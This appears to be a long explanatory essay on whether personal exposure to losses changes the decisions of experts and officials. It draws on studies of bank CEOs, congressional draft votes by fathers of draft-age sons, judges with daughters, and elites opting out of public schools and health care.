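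Johnson and Rehavi found that providers' financial incentives affected the treatment of mothers who weren't doctors but had little effect on the treatment of those who were, presumably because a doctor can tell when an operation is unnecessary. The difference lay in what the patient knew, since the obstetrician had no more at stake when the patient was a doctor. So a client's knowledge can partly substitute for making the expert bear losses.

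### Bank chiefs who kept their shares

Taleb and Sandis complain that corporate managers collect bonuses in good years and don't pay them back in bad ones. But many bank chiefs lost a great deal in 2008 because they owned shares in their own banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined 98 American banks and other lenders. At the end of 2006 the median chief held shares and options worth more than eight times that year's pay. By the end of 2008 the average chief had lost $31.5 million on shares, about half their value, and the median chief had lost $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of the chiefs reported selling no shares. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for hedges that would have protected the chiefs against a fall in the share price, and found none.

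Yet banks whose CEOs had more money at stake did no better, and on some measures did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each CEO's stake by the dollars the CEO would gain if the bank's shares rose by 1 percent. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. The percentage of the bank that the CEO owned had no clear relation to returns. Neither cash bonuses nor options, which critics had blamed for the crisis, predicted worse returns once the researchers allowed for other differences between banks.

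Chief executives who were most confident in their banks may have kept more shares, so confidence could explain both the large stakes and the losses. The loss figures also start at the end of 2006, so they leave out any gains chief executives had already made during the boom. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) describe the rival view that executive pay encouraged excessive risks that benefited executives at the expense of long-term shareholders.

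The value of a bank's shares is a poor measure of the harm the bank can do. Shareholders keep the gains from a risky loan, while depositors, other lenders or taxpayers absorb any losses beyond the bank's capital. A chief executive who owns many shares therefore shares the fate of shareholders. The California presidents owed money to depositors when their banks failed, which tied them more closely to the people they could harm.

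Still, the simplest explanation is that so many chiefs kept their shares because they didn't see the crash coming. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, found similar behaviour among lower-ranking managers who traded and packaged mortgages. They took the managers' names from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and traced their own house purchases through public records. They compared them with lawyers outside property law and stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders.

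The mortgage specialists bought second homes and moved to more expensive homes from 2004 to 2006, when prices were close to their peak. Their housing investments did significantly worse than those of the lawyers and analysts. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see everything these people owned, so some may have protected themselves by betting against the housing market. But people who knew a crash was coming would be very unlikely to buy a second home.

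Exposure to losses makes people act on their beliefs, which doesn't help when the beliefs are wrong. Suppose the manager with the hidden-loss strategy bears 20 percent of both gains and losses but sincerely believes that the chance of a loss is one in 1,000. She expects to make about 0.17 a year, so she goes ahead. A bigger share of both would make her more eager. As long as her share of the gains equals her share of the losses, she will take the strategy whenever she puts the chance of a loss below one in 151.

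Taleb and Sandis concede in a footnote that overconfident chief executives sometimes take more risk because they have invested in their own companies. They add that chief executives who understand risk poorly are more likely to ruin themselves. Ruin would eventually remove them, but the average chief executive in 2008 still had half of his or her shareholding left.

### When fear of loss does harm

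Penalties can also make experts too careful. Doctors practice defensive medicine when they order tests, or avoid difficult patients, mainly to prevent lawsuits. Suppose a scan costs $1,000, and for one patient in 10,000 it catches a condition that would cause $1 million of harm if missed. The scan prevents $100 of harm on average, so it isn't worth the money. But a doctor who would lose $200,000 in a lawsuit for missing the condition saves herself $20 on average by ordering the scan, and the patient's insurer pays for it.

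The doctor orders the scan because she bears a fifth of the loss from a missed diagnosis and none of the cost of the scan. If she also paid a fifth of that cost, $200, she wouldn't order it. Raising the penalty for missed diagnoses would only give her a stronger reason to order useless scans.

Even someone who bears a fair share of both gains and losses may be too cautious if the loss would be ruinous. A banker who could lose her house may refuse a loan that would be profitable on average. *Choosing To Fail* (Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee, 2026) found both benefits and drawbacks to this caution by comparing California's state banks with national banks in the years around the Panic of 1893. The national banks' shareholders had "double liability", which meant they could lose their investment plus a further sum up to the face value of their shares.

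At the state banks, managers with more to lose tended to close their banks voluntarily and in good order before the banks failed. This protected depositors, but it also deepened the fall in lending during downturns, when businesses most needed credit. Diao and colleagues warn that proposals to make today's investment bankers personally liable could similarly make it harder for small, fast-growing companies to raise money.

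### Losses too large to pay

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose only what they invested. Anyone who runs out of money reaches a similar limit (lawyers call such a person judgment-proof). Suppose the manager with the hidden-loss strategy has agreed to bear 20 percent of losses but has assets of only 10. After a loss of 150, she owes 30 but can pay only 10. She now expects to make 0.098 a year instead of losing 0.102, so she takes the strategy after all.

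Her 10 covers her share of any loss up to 50. Above that, she loses the same 10 whether the loss is 150 or 15,000. She therefore has a reason to avoid moderate losses but not to stop a large loss from growing. If she can choose, she will prefer one huge loss every hundred years to a moderate loss every ten.

Studies of pollution provide some evidence that such limits matter. Diao and colleagues cite Akey and Appel (2021), who found that company subsidiaries released more toxic substances when they had stronger protection from clean-up costs. They also cite Bucourt (2024), who found that companies in Ontario improved their environmental performance after the province made executives and directors liable for toxic contamination.

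Hammurabi's penalty is also limited, because a builder has only one life to lose, whether the collapse kills one owner or, in a modern tower block, three hundred people. Taleb and Sandis go beyond penalties and say that certain people should never make some decisions that could endanger a whole system. Where nobody can enforce skin in the game, they would change the system so that errors do less damage, for instance by moving decisions from national to local government. Neither remedy depends on the decider having anything to lose, so both could apply to an AI delegate.

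## Do officials decide differently when they are personally exposed?

Unlike a banker, who may lose his savings if he misjudges a risk, a king who misjudges a war mostly loses other people's lives. Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that war is "the easiest thing in the world to decide upon" for a ruler who owns the state instead of belonging to it. Such a ruler keeps his banquets, hunts and country houses, so he can start a war for trivial reasons, as if it were a "pleasure party", and leave his diplomats to justify it. In a footnote, Kant tells of a Bulgarian prince who refused a Greek emperor's offer to settle their quarrel by a duel, saying that a smith who owns tongs doesn't pull hot iron out of the fire with his hands.

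Kant expected people to be much more cautious about starting a war if citizens had to consent to it, since those citizens would have to fight it, pay for it and repair the damage. He also wanted to forbid states to borrow for wars, because credit lets a ruler start a war that taxpayers only pay for later.

But Kant favoured representative government and thought direct democracy despotic, so the representatives who consent to a war on the citizens' behalf may never have to fight in it. This problem came up in Congress in April 1917, during the debate on conscription for the First World War. Hubert Stephens of Mississippi proposed an amendment to make members of Congress liable to the draft. Frank Clark of Florida supported him, calling it cowardly to declare war and send young boys to fight "while our precious hides are exempt". The House rejected the amendment, 130 to 86. McGuirk, Hilger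 and Miller (2023) retell the episode in *No Kin in the Game*, which they believe is the first study to test Kant's idea with something close to an experiment.

### Fathers and the draft

Most members were too old to serve (their average age at the time of voting was about 55), but many had sons who weren't. McGuirk and colleagues collected 248 roll-call votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974, covering both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. They kept the 140 that were clearly for or against the draft, judging partly from newspaper reports of the time because a measure's wording could be misleading. For example, an amendment to conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered within 90 days sounds favourable to the draft, but isolationists backed it because the original bill would have drafted men without first asking for volunteers.

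They then traced the members' children through census records, obituaries and biographies. The full sample has 2,287 legislators, 5,737 children and 26,373 individual votes, of which 58 percent favoured conscription.

McGuirk and colleagues compared members who had a draft-age son with members who had a draft-age daughter, holding constant how many children and how many sons each had. They counted a child as draft-age from four years below the lower age limit for the draft, because a 15-year-old may well reach 19 before the war ends. They compared sons with daughters because chance decides a child's sex. Comparing fathers of sons with everyone else would prove little, since people with children of military age are older and may differ in their politics.

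The main comparison uses 103 of the 140 votes, on which 1,427 members with a draft-age child cast 9,920 votes. The other 37 were about the age limits themselves and are harder to interpret, because raising the upper limit from 30 to 35 exposes a man of 32 to the draft but makes the army less likely to pick a man of 22. McGuirk and colleagues analysed these votes separately and found similar effects.

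| Comparison | Difference in support for conscription |
|---|---|
| Draft-age son, against draft-age daughter | 7 to 11 points lower |
| Same member, when a son is of draft age | 6 to 11 points lower |
| Only son just over the upper age limit, against just under | 18.8 points higher |
| Only daughter just over the limit, against just under | 0.4 points lower (indistinguishable from zero) |

The smaller figures in the first row come from comparing members voting on the same measure, which seems the fairer test. Even 7 points is substantial. By comparison, members were about 11 points more likely to support conscription when the president belonged to their own party, and party loyalty is one of the strongest forces in Congress.

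Having a teenage son might change a parent's politics for reasons unrelated to the army, but the draft's upper age limit makes it possible to check. A man just over the limit is much like a man just under it, except that the government can't draft him. Members whose only son had just passed the limit were far more willing to vote for conscription, while an only daughter passing the same age made no difference. The 18.8-point estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 34.

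The comparison between sons and daughters may also understate the effect, because a draft-age daughter may have a draft-age husband. Members with daughters but no sons supported conscription in 61 percent of votes when a daughter was of draft age and 67 percent when none was.

McGuirk and colleagues also identified well-known hawks and doves in each Congress and measured how often other members sided with the hawks. On votes unrelated to the draft, members with draft-age sons were as hawkish as members with draft-age daughters, to within about a point.

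### What happens when a son turns 26

Exposure could have changed these votes by giving fathers information. A congressman whose son may have to fight has a reason to read casualty reports and talk to veterans, and he may conclude that the draft is a bad policy for everyone. If so, he should keep opposing it after his son is safe, because he still knows what he learned.

McGuirk and colleagues tested this by following members whose youngest son passed the upper age limit for conscription, often 25, and comparing them with members whose youngest daughter passed the same age. A year after the son became too old, the average father was 12.7 percentage points more likely to support conscription than he had been a year before. The son's birthday hadn't changed what his father knew about war or what voters wanted. McGuirk and colleagues conclude that the father had been voting in his own interest.

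The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. Estimates range from 7.8 to 13.9 points, depending on which other factors the researchers allowed for. The rise also varied from year to year. In their fullest version, support was 12.5 points higher one year after the son passed the limit, 3.5 points higher after two years and 12.3 points higher after three. Some of that variation must be noise. The same rise could also appear if fathers never voted selfishly but stopped thinking about the draft once it no longer concerned their families.

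"Self-interest" is an odd name for a father's fear for his son. The father was in no danger himself, and was exposed to the harm only because he cared about his son. That care was narrow, since fathers whose own sons had become too old were more willing to draft other people's. Madison's hope that lawmakers would hold back from laws that hurt "themselves and their friends" seems justified here, but only while the law could hurt them.

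The danger to any one son was fairly small. Over the four wars, about one registered man in 500 died in battle, and the sons of powerful families had ways to avoid serving. By one estimate, about a quarter of eligible men from privileged groups served in Vietnam. Some members lost sons, including Edward Pou of North Carolina in the First World War and John Murdock of Arizona in the Second. But a father who multiplied a one in 500 risk by the small chance that his own vote would decide the matter would have had little reason to change his vote. Fathers did change their votes, which suggests that fear for a child has a stronger effect than the expected-loss arithmetic of the official with 500 dollars to gain.

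McGuirk and colleagues also estimated how Congress would have voted if every member had had a draft-age son. Of the 103 votes, 88 went in favour of conscription, but in 30 of those, most members with draft-age sons voted against it. The estimate is that those 30 would have gone the other way. They include votes that defeated a 1970 attempt to end the draft by raising military pay and a 1971 attempt to withdraw from Southeast Asia, two years before the Paris peace agreement. This assumes that party leaders would have put the same bills to the vote, which is unlikely if they had known they would lose. A more cautious estimate is that 19 of the 88 would have gone the other way, because their margins were smaller than the 7.6-point effect of having a son.

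### Voters who wanted the draft

Voters in 1918 apparently disliked the reluctance of legislators with draft-age sons, which Kant would probably have welcomed. In the First World War, these members were about 28 percentage points less likely to win their next election than similar members with draft-age daughters. In the Second World War they were about 8 points less likely to win, and in Korea and Vietnam combined they were 3 or 4 points more likely, but neither later difference is distinguishable from zero.

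McGuirk and colleagues attribute the change to the draft's popularity. Polls show public support for conscription falling from around 70 percent in 1945 to around 20 percent in 2003. There were no such polls in 1917, so they compared senators who were close to an election with those who were not, since only a third of senators face voters in any election year. During Korea and Vietnam, senators close to an election were about 5 points less likely to support the draft than colleagues voting on the same measure. During the First World War they seem to have been more likely to support it, though most of those estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. So in 1917 the fathers were apparently voting against something their constituents wanted, and their constituents voted them out for it.

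The 28-point figure calls for caution because it comes from only 229 legislators, and the data are compatible with anything from under 10 to over 45 points. Draft votes alone also can't easily explain an effect this large. If having a son changed a member's vote about one time in ten, and voters defeated every member whose vote changed, these members' chance of winning would fall by only about 10 points, unless different members changed their votes on different bills. Fathers of draft-age sons may also have lost for other reasons, perhaps because they campaigned less while worrying about their sons.

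If the explanation is right, exposure led these members to disagree with their voters in 1917 and to agree with them by 1970, because public opinion had changed while the fathers' reasons stayed the same. Exposure didn't give them any particular reason in either case to find out what the public wanted.

Voters can be wrong about their own interests. The government had promoted the First World War with propaganda and censorship, so a congressman who opposed the draft because he feared for his son may have judged the war better than his constituents did. He may equally have judged it worse, because having a son made him feel an extra share of the draft's burden but no extra share of whatever the country gained from having an army. A legislature made up entirely of such fathers might refuse to raise an army that the country badly needed. Similarly, a doctor who is penalized for missed diagnoses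 but not for scans orders too many scans.

### Daughters and women's rights

McGuirk and colleagues took their basic method from the economist Ebonya Washington's *Female Socialization* (2008), which compared members of the House who had the same number of children but different numbers of daughters. Each daughter made a member more likely to vote liberally, particularly on reproductive rights. Washington measured votes with scorecards that an outside association had compiled, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Daughters Vote*.

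Legislators with daughters have a less immediate stake in votes on abortion than those with draft-age sons have in votes on conscription, since an abortion vote may not affect a daughter for years, if ever. Washington's explanation, as Costa and colleagues (2019) summarise it in *Family Ties*, was that raising daughters makes legislators more sympathetic to women's concerns, and so more liberal.

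The finding has not held up well. Washington studied votes from 1997 to 2005, but Costa and colleagues found no such effect from 2007 to 2017. One possible reason was that the parties had become too polarised for members to let their families influence their votes. Donald Green and three colleagues tested that idea with 20 Congresses starting in 1981, when the parties were less far apart. If polarisation had suppressed the effect, it should have been larger in the earlier years, but it wasn't. A University of Chicago summary, *Having daughters might not move politicians' votes on women's issues* (2023), reports that Green's team reproduced both earlier results and found a positive effect only in the period Washington studied.

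That is a warning about the conscription study as well, because it also compares members of Congress who have sons with those who have daughters. But it has two advantages. The effect on draft votes goes in the same direction in all three periods (the First World War, the Second, and Korea and Vietnam together), a test that Washington's finding failed. The draft's age limit also allows a second comparison, among legislators who all have sons, between those whose sons could still be drafted and those whose sons were too old. Researchers can't run an equivalent test on women's issues, because a law on equal pay doesn't stop applying to a daughter at a certain age.

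### Judges with daughters

Federal judges in the United States hold office for life, so pressure from voters can't explain their decisions. In *Identifying Judicial Empathy*, Glynn and Sen (2015) studied judges of the US Courts of Appeals, the level below the Supreme Court. They gathered 990 cases from 1996 to 2002 that involved women's rights or discrimination against women, most of them about employment. In these cases, 244 judges cast 2,674 votes, and Glynn and Sen found family details for 224 of them. These judges can't request particular cases, so those with daughters could not have picked the ones they cared about.

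Judges with at least one daughter sided with the woman or the women's group about 7 percentage points more often than judges with the same number of children but no daughters. The effect came mainly from judges appointed by Republican presidents. The legal news site Above the Law reports a larger figure from the same study, 16 percent for judges with one daughter compared with judges with one son. But only 21 of the 224 judges had exactly one child, so a few judges could account for much of the larger figure.

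Glynn and Sen considered four explanations:

- Judges learn from a daughter what women face at work.
- They want to protect her, in which case they should also be harsher in criminal cases, especially rape and sexual assault.
- She argues with them at dinner. (Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote the Supreme Court's 1973 abortion decision, had three daughters who did.)
- They have a financial interest in her career, and so in laws against discrimination.

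Having a second or third daughter made no further measurable difference. This counts against the explanation that daughters sway judges by arguing with them at dinner, since three daughters can apply more pressure than one. It fits the explanation that judges learn from having a daughter, since one is enough to teach the main lesson. The effect was concentrated among Republican appointees, but this is weak evidence for any one explanation, because under all of them the change would be easier to see in judges who started out less sympathetic.

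If learning explains the effect, having a daughter gave the judge information but no new personal motive, much as a water commissioner might learn from his own tap water that something is wrong. Glynn and Sen didn't have the children's ages, so they couldn't check whether the effect faded as daughters grew older, as McGuirk and colleagues could with sons. Almost all their cases also come from the years in which Washington found her effect in Congress, and nobody has been able to extend that effect to other years. Until someone repeats the study on later cases, the 7-point effect is best treated as suggestive.

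### Changing the ruler or changing the voters

A government can also change officials' stakes by changing who the officials are. India reserved the position of village council head for women in randomly chosen councils, and Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) compared those councils with unreserved ones. As McGuirk and colleagues describe the results, the reserved councils provided a significantly different mix of public goods, closer to what women wanted, even though the same people were voting.

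Because the government assigned the reservations by lot, this is stronger evidence than the daughters studies that an official's own life affects public decisions, but it is weaker evidence about exposure in particular. A woman who heads a council may suffer from a bad service that male heads rarely use, but she may also know more about it or care more about other women, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. About half the village were also women, so when she favoured her own interests she moved policy towards people whom earlier heads had presumably neglected. A congressman acting out of fear for his son did not automatically serve his constituents in this way.

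Officials with no new personal stake in a policy can still change their decisions when the people it affects gain the power to vote them out. McGuirk and colleagues cite a study by Grant Miller (2008), which found that legislators shifted towards women's preferences immediately after American women gained the vote, although male legislators were no more exposed to women's problems than before. They also cite Cascio and Washington (2014), which found that after Black voting rights expanded in the American South, state funds increased more in counties with larger Black populations.

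### Money and belief

Reformers worry most about financial stakes, which are unusually hard to study. Suppose a weapons company gives money to a senator who then votes for a war. The money may have bought her vote, but the company may also have supported her because she was already a hawk, or many of its workers may live in her state. Similarly, a legislator who believes that banks are good for the country may buy bank stocks and vote for a bank rescue that she would have supported without owning any.

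Some researchers doubt that money buys many votes. McGuirk and colleagues cite Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), who argue that if campaign contributions were a good investment, companies would spend far more on them, given the trillions of dollars that governments hand out. The conscription study avoids this difficulty by looking at legislators' sons, since nobody chooses a son's sex or birthday to match his politics. It shows that legislators respond to a private stake, which makes it more plausible that they also respond to money, though a father may resist a bribe that is worth much less to him than his child.

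Private stakes are also a fairly small part of how legislators decide to vote. Steven Levitt (1996) estimated that a senator's own ideology has about 60 percent of the weight in that decision, more than voters and party combined. McGuirk and colleagues used his estimate for party loyalty to calculate that a personal stake, such as having a draft-age son, has about a tenth. They call the calculation coarse, but it is consistent with their finding that an average of 56 percent of members with draft-age sons still voted for conscription.

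Overall, the evidence supports Kant on the narrow point that people are slower to impose a serious, immediate harm when it could affect their own family. It gives much less support to the hope that a personal stake makes officials serve the public. Officials with a stake favour whatever suits their own situation. Their preference was apparently unpopular in 1917 and popular by 1970, and in India half the village shared it.

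An AI delegate deciding on a draft would have no son to lose, so it would lack the fathers' reason to hesitate. The same concern applies to the AI models that researchers have put in charge of simulated nuclear crises. But the draft delegate would also have no reason to favour men of 26 over men of 25, so its vote wouldn't change when a particular man turned 26. Removing personal exposure removes a bias as well as a restraint, and whether that is an improvement depends on what else the delegate has been trained to consider.

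## When elites stop using public services

People who dislike a public service can often buy a private one instead, whereas a congressman couldn't change his son's age to keep him out of the army. An official who pays for a private school, a private doctor, a security guard or an air filter escapes most of the harm from a bad decision about the public version. The official also has more reason to pay as the public version gets worse.

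### Who leaves first

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the consequences in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He called leaving a failing service "exit" and complaining in order to improve it "voice". One of his starting points was the Nigerian railway, which ran badly even though trucks competed with it for cargo such as peanuts, grown some 800 miles from the ports. Losing customers put little pressure on the railway's managers because the treasury covered its losses, and the customers who would have complained loudest were the first to switch to trucks.

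Hirschman thought this could happen wherever quality falls and people can pay more for something better. The customers who care most about quality may then be the first to leave, whereas a price rise drives away those who valued the product least.

Labaree (2021), in *No Exit*, finds the same problem in American public schools. Parents can vote for school board members, speak at meetings or complain to the principal, and schools are fairly sensitive to this pressure. But the most dissatisfied and influential parents tend to move to a suburb or pay for a private school, which leaves the old school with its funding intact and little incentive to change.

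Public schools don't always lose out when parents leave. Magness, in *School Vouchers and the Inverse-Hirschman Scenario*, asks what happens if vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schools, attract the most racist parents. That was a real possibility in the American South around 1960, when some white parents wanted vouchers so that their children could stay in segregated schools. Hirschman himself later described how exit strengthened voice in East Germany in 1989, when the sight of so many people leaving encouraged others to stay and protest.

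### Why leavers might vote for less

People who switch to private services can still support the public ones politically. Dowding and John, in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, distinguish private complaints from voting and collective action, and a patient who leaves a public hospital gives up only private complaints. Labaree hopes such people will still use their votes and collective action. He argues that a family that takes its children out of public schools must still live among the voters and workers those schools produce, so it has good reason to stay loyal to the schools. But each family's remaining stake is small and felt only years later, while the family pays the taxes now.

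Busemeyer and Iversen (2020), in *The Welfare State with Private Alternatives*, set out the conflict in a simple model. Everyone pays the same percentage of income in tax and receives the same service. Let *a* be how much people value the service compared with their other spending, *p* the share of income a person spends on a private alternative, and *r* that person's income divided by the average. The person's preferred tax rate is

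*t* = (*a* − *p* × (*a* + *r*)) / (1 + *a*).

If there is no private alternative, *p* is zero and income drops out of the formula. When *a* is 0.25, rich and poor both want a tax rate of 20 percent. The rich pay more for the same service, but they can spare the money more easily, and in this model the two effects cancel out. If people instead spend 5 percent of their income on a private alternative, someone on an average income wants a tax rate of 15 percent, and someone on three times the average wants 7 percent.

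The split grows sharper when people choose how much to spend privately. A person on three times the average income gets a third of a dollar in services for each dollar of tax, but a full dollar's worth by buying them directly. In the basic model, people who choose to buy privately want the tax to be zero. Busemeyer and Iversen add that no private company sells insurance against being poor, so even the well-off should want a cheap safety net.

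They tested the idea with a 2006 survey of more than 19,000 people in 20 rich countries. They compared pensions, which people in many countries can buy privately, with unemployment benefits, which they mostly can't. Richer people were less supportive of extra spending on either. Income affected support for spending on unemployment benefits about twice as much in Norway, which targeted them most at the poor, as in the countries that targeted them least. For pensions, income affected support only about a third as much in countries whose schemes favoured the poor, such as Ireland, as in countries whose schemes didn't, such as the Netherlands.

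This fits the model, because people with private pensions have more reason to resist a generous public pension for everyone than a modest one for the poor. But the pension result shrinks by two-thirds and becomes statistically weak once Busemeyer and Iversen control for fixed differences between countries. They also accept that a survey from a single year can't rule out the reverse explanation, that countries where public pensions had less support developed more private ones.

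### What people with private insurance think of public hospitals

The same effect can be tested in medicine in Catalonia, where many people buy private insurance while still paying for the public health system through their taxes. Costa-Font and Jofre-Bonet (2008), in *Is there a ‘Secession of the Wealthy’?*, used responses from 11,567 people in a mid-1990s survey. About 19 percent of those surveyed had private insurance, and about 5 percent said the public system should be "completely changed". Having private insurance raised the chance of giving that answer by about 6 percentage points, after allowing for income, age, education and health.

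Dissatisfied people may be more likely to buy insurance. Costa-Font and Jofre-Bonet tried to correct for this using differences in insurance prices, and the estimate barely changed. This check is weak because they estimated the price from age and sex when they had no price for someone, and four-fifths of the sample had no policy.

A bigger problem is that the answer is ambiguous. Costa-Font and Jofre-Bonet treat a wish to change the system completely as a lack of support for it, but a patient who has waited a year for an operation might give the same answer and want the government to spend twice as much. Privately insured Catalans also kept using public hospitals for emergencies and high-technology care, so they had reason to care about at least those parts of the system.

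Some support for public services does not depend on using them. In *The Value of Public Health*, Adsera, Arenas and Boix (2024) asked about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary societies, which varied at random in whether they had public health care, whether they had free elections, how equal they were, and what income the respondent would have. They used the choices to estimate how much extra income would make up for losing public health care. As a share of their country's average income, the average respondent would have needed about 200 percent in France, 65 percent in Brazil and 54 percent in the United States.

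Wealthier people valued public health care less in France and the United States, but not in Brazil. This difference came from wealthy people who were on the political right or thought that success depends on effort. Adsera and colleagues conclude that concern for others drives much of the demand for public health care. If so, rich people who care about other patients may keep supporting public hospitals after buying private insurance, and those who don't may never have supported them much.

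### Where Brazilian towns spent extra money

Budgets matter more than opinions, and Brazil offers better evidence on budgets. Its richest families rely heavily on private schools. In 2011 only 38 percent of their children attended public primary schools, compared with nearly all children from poor households, according to J-PAL, a research centre that studies poverty.

Kosec (2014), in *Relying on the private sector*, studied what Brazilian municipalities did with extra revenue between 1995 and 2008. Quirks in federal transfer rules gave some of them increases unrelated to their own choices, which makes it easier to separate cause from effect. Municipalities with higher median incomes or more inequality put less of the new money into education and were less likely to expand public enrolment. They were more likely to save it or spend it on things like parks and roads, which rich people use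 too.

An earlier version, *Politics and preschool* (Kosec, 2011), found suggestive evidence for two explanations. In rich and unequal places, fewer people want public preschools, and each poor person who does want them has less influence over politicians. Only the first explanation is about exit, because the second would still apply if every rich family used the public preschool and liked it.

Yet Kosec found no sign that the public schools got worse. If anything, rich and unequal municipalities were more likely to improve their schools' resources and test scores after a rise in revenue. She attributes this to their heavy use of private education. With fewer children in public schools, a smaller share of the new money could still provide more per pupil.

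### When the people who leave do the rest a favour

Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate gave a theoretical reason to expect this in 1991. Rich people who buy private care still pay taxes for the public care they don't use, so their departure transfers money to the people who stay. This only works if the public service is mediocre enough for the rich to want to leave. If it improves so much that they come back, the transfer shrinks.

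Dennis Epple and Richard Romano's *Ends Against the Middle* (1996) adds voting to the argument. At any tax rate, each person who leaves a public service increases the money available per remaining user. But people who leave prefer a lower tax rate, and some poor voters may side with them because they would rather keep the cash. Middle-income families, who rely on the service and want it to be good, can then lose to a coalition of the rich and the poor.

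A hypothetical school shows how much politics can take away. It has 100 pupils and a budget of $1 million, of which $300,000 goes on buildings regardless of the number of pupils. That leaves $7,000 per pupil for teaching before 20 pupils leave for private schools.

| Budget cut after 20 pupils leave | Left for teaching | Per remaining pupil |
|---|---|---|
| None | $700,000 | $8,750 |
| 10% | $600,000 | $7,500 |
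| 14% | $560,000 | $7,000 |
| 20% | $500,000 | $6,250 |
| 30% | $400,000 | $5,000 |

The remaining pupils gain as long as voters cut the budget by less than 14 percent. Without the fixed cost of the buildings, the limit would be 20 percent, the same as the share of pupils who left.

So leavers help most when they are too few to win a vote on the budget and cannot stop paying for the public service. They help less where the law lets them take their contributions with them, as Germany does for higher earners who choose private health insurance. They may also do harm by hiring away staff. If a private clinic hires a surgeon from a public hospital, the hospital has one fewer patient waiting but also one fewer surgeon.

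The table leaves out voice, which is hard to express in money. If the 20 families who left were the ones who made the school replace a bad teacher, the others could have more money per child and still get a worse education. Voice probably matters most where outsiders can't easily measure quality. Test scores are public in Brazil, so a mayor there can see that a school is failing without hearing from parents.

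Evidence from Europe is less encouraging than Kosec's. Developments Today's *A long-running debate over public and private care gets new evidence* describes research at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology on more than 300,000 people in 20 countries between 2002 and 2022. Where more people took out private health insurance, the whole population's health tended to get worse. This counts against the idea that private patients relieve pressure on everyone else, although people may also have bought insurance because the public system was already failing.

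### The summer Parliament could smell the Thames

Sometimes nobody can opt out of a public service. By the 1850s London's sewers emptied into the Thames, which also supplied much of the city's drinking water. Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848–49 and more than 10,000 in 1853–54, and the poor districts south of the river suffered especially badly. By 1856 Joseph Bazalgette, engineer to the new Metropolitan Board of Works, had drawn up a plan for large sewers to carry the waste east of the city. Two years later the Board was still arguing with the government about where the sewers should end and who should pay.

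In the hot June of 1858, the river stank so badly that staff at the Houses of Parliament hung curtains soaked in chloride of lime over the windows, and members talked of moving elsewhere. Most doctors believed that foul air caused cholera, so members had reason to think that the smell could kill them. *The Times* remarked that Parliament had almost had to act "by the force of sheer stench". On 15 July Benjamin Disraeli, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, introduced a bill that let the Board borrow £3 million and build without the government's approval of its plans, and it became law on 2 August.

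The plan already existed, but one summer of the smell at Westminster seems to have ended the quarrel over it, after some 25,000 deaths had failed to. The deaths fell mostly on people other than the officials. In terms of the earlier model, the stench put *e*, the official's own share of the harm, close to 1.

Members were wrong about how cholera spreads, since people catch it from contaminated water, but by luck sewers were the right remedy for both the smell and the disease. Bazalgette's pipes solved the problem first for those who had complained. The pipes released untreated sewage into the river several miles downstream, where it polluted the water for decades. When cholera returned in 1866, it killed more than 5,000 people, mostly in the East End, where the new system was unfinished.

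### Why the rich paid for other people's drains

*In Care of the State* (1988), by the Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan, gives a more general explanation. Cholera killed more of the poor, but it frightened the rich because they could catch it too. Many of the rich moved to cleaner districts, but they still needed servants, workers and shops, so disease among the poor endangered them in a way that hunger did not.

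Fear alone isn't enough to get a sewer built, because each rich household would benefit from a cleaner city even if it paid nothing. De Swaan argues that cities overcame this problem because piped water and drains began partly as comforts that wealthy households bought for themselves. As more streets joined, the cost of each new connection fell. Eventually only the poorest districts lacked pipes, and the authorities could make connection compulsory there at a price the rest of the city would accept.

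This depends on elites having no cheaper way to protect themselves. If wealthy Londoners could have bought a reliable cholera vaccine in 1850, the case for draining the slums would have rested much more on sympathy. Air pollution is an intermediate case, because purifiers protect people indoors but even leaders have to go outside sometimes. In 2011 the *New York Times* reported that a Chinese company was advertising the air purifiers it had installed in the compound where China's leaders live and work.

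### An order to use the state's schools

A court can try to forbid elites from leaving public services. In August 2015 Justice Sudhir Agarwal of the Allahabad High Court, in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, was hearing a dispute about how the state selected teachers. The Week reported that the state's schools were short of nearly 300,000 teachers, and that two of its junior ministers for primary education had chosen private schools for their children.

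Agarwal ordered the state to ensure that officials, judges, elected representatives and local government employees sent their children to its primary schools. He reasoned that they would not otherwise be "serious enough to look into the requirements of these schools". *Why Aren't Public Servants' Kids Being Sent To Govt Schools* (Mandhani, 2018) reports that anyone who used a private school instead would have to pay the state an amount equal to the fees every month. The state had six months to prepare.

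*Akhilesh Yadav not keen to implement HC order* (Pandey, June 2016) reported that the government had taken no steps to implement the court's order, though the new system should have started that school year. Governance Now's *Kids of the elite in sarkari school* reports that an activist went on hunger strike. The High Court later refused to begin contempt proceedings, and in October 2018 a lawyer was asking the Supreme Court to intervene.

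The order relied on officials to end their own privilege, much as Madison relied on Congress not to exempt itself. Its design was also doubtful. A senior official could pay the penalty, which doubled the cost of private schooling, and leave his children where they were. The Week describes a less senior employee, an office messenger who earned 6,000 rupees a month and still paid for private schooling. He could hardly have afforded to pay double, so his children would probably have had to change schools, even though he had no power to hire teachers.

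Better enforcement might have improved only some schools. India's central government already runs a separate chain, the Kendriya Vidyalayas, which gives priority to the children of central government employees and has a much better reputation than ordinary state schools. Officials in Uttar Pradesh could have sent their children to a few schools near their offices and improved only those. The court would have needed to assign the children by lot to expose officials to the typical school, and the children would have suffered from any delay in improving it.

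### Presidents who fly abroad for treatment

National leaders can go abroad for medical care instead of relying on their own country's health system, often at public expense. Zimbabwe's former president Robert Mugabe died in a Singapore hospital in 2019. In 2016, Nigeria's then president Muhammadu Buhari said his government would not encourage spending public money on officials' treatment abroad if Nigerian doctors could provide it. Weeks later he flew to London for treatment of an ear infection. He spent more than 100 days there on medical leave in 2017 and died in a London clinic in 2025.

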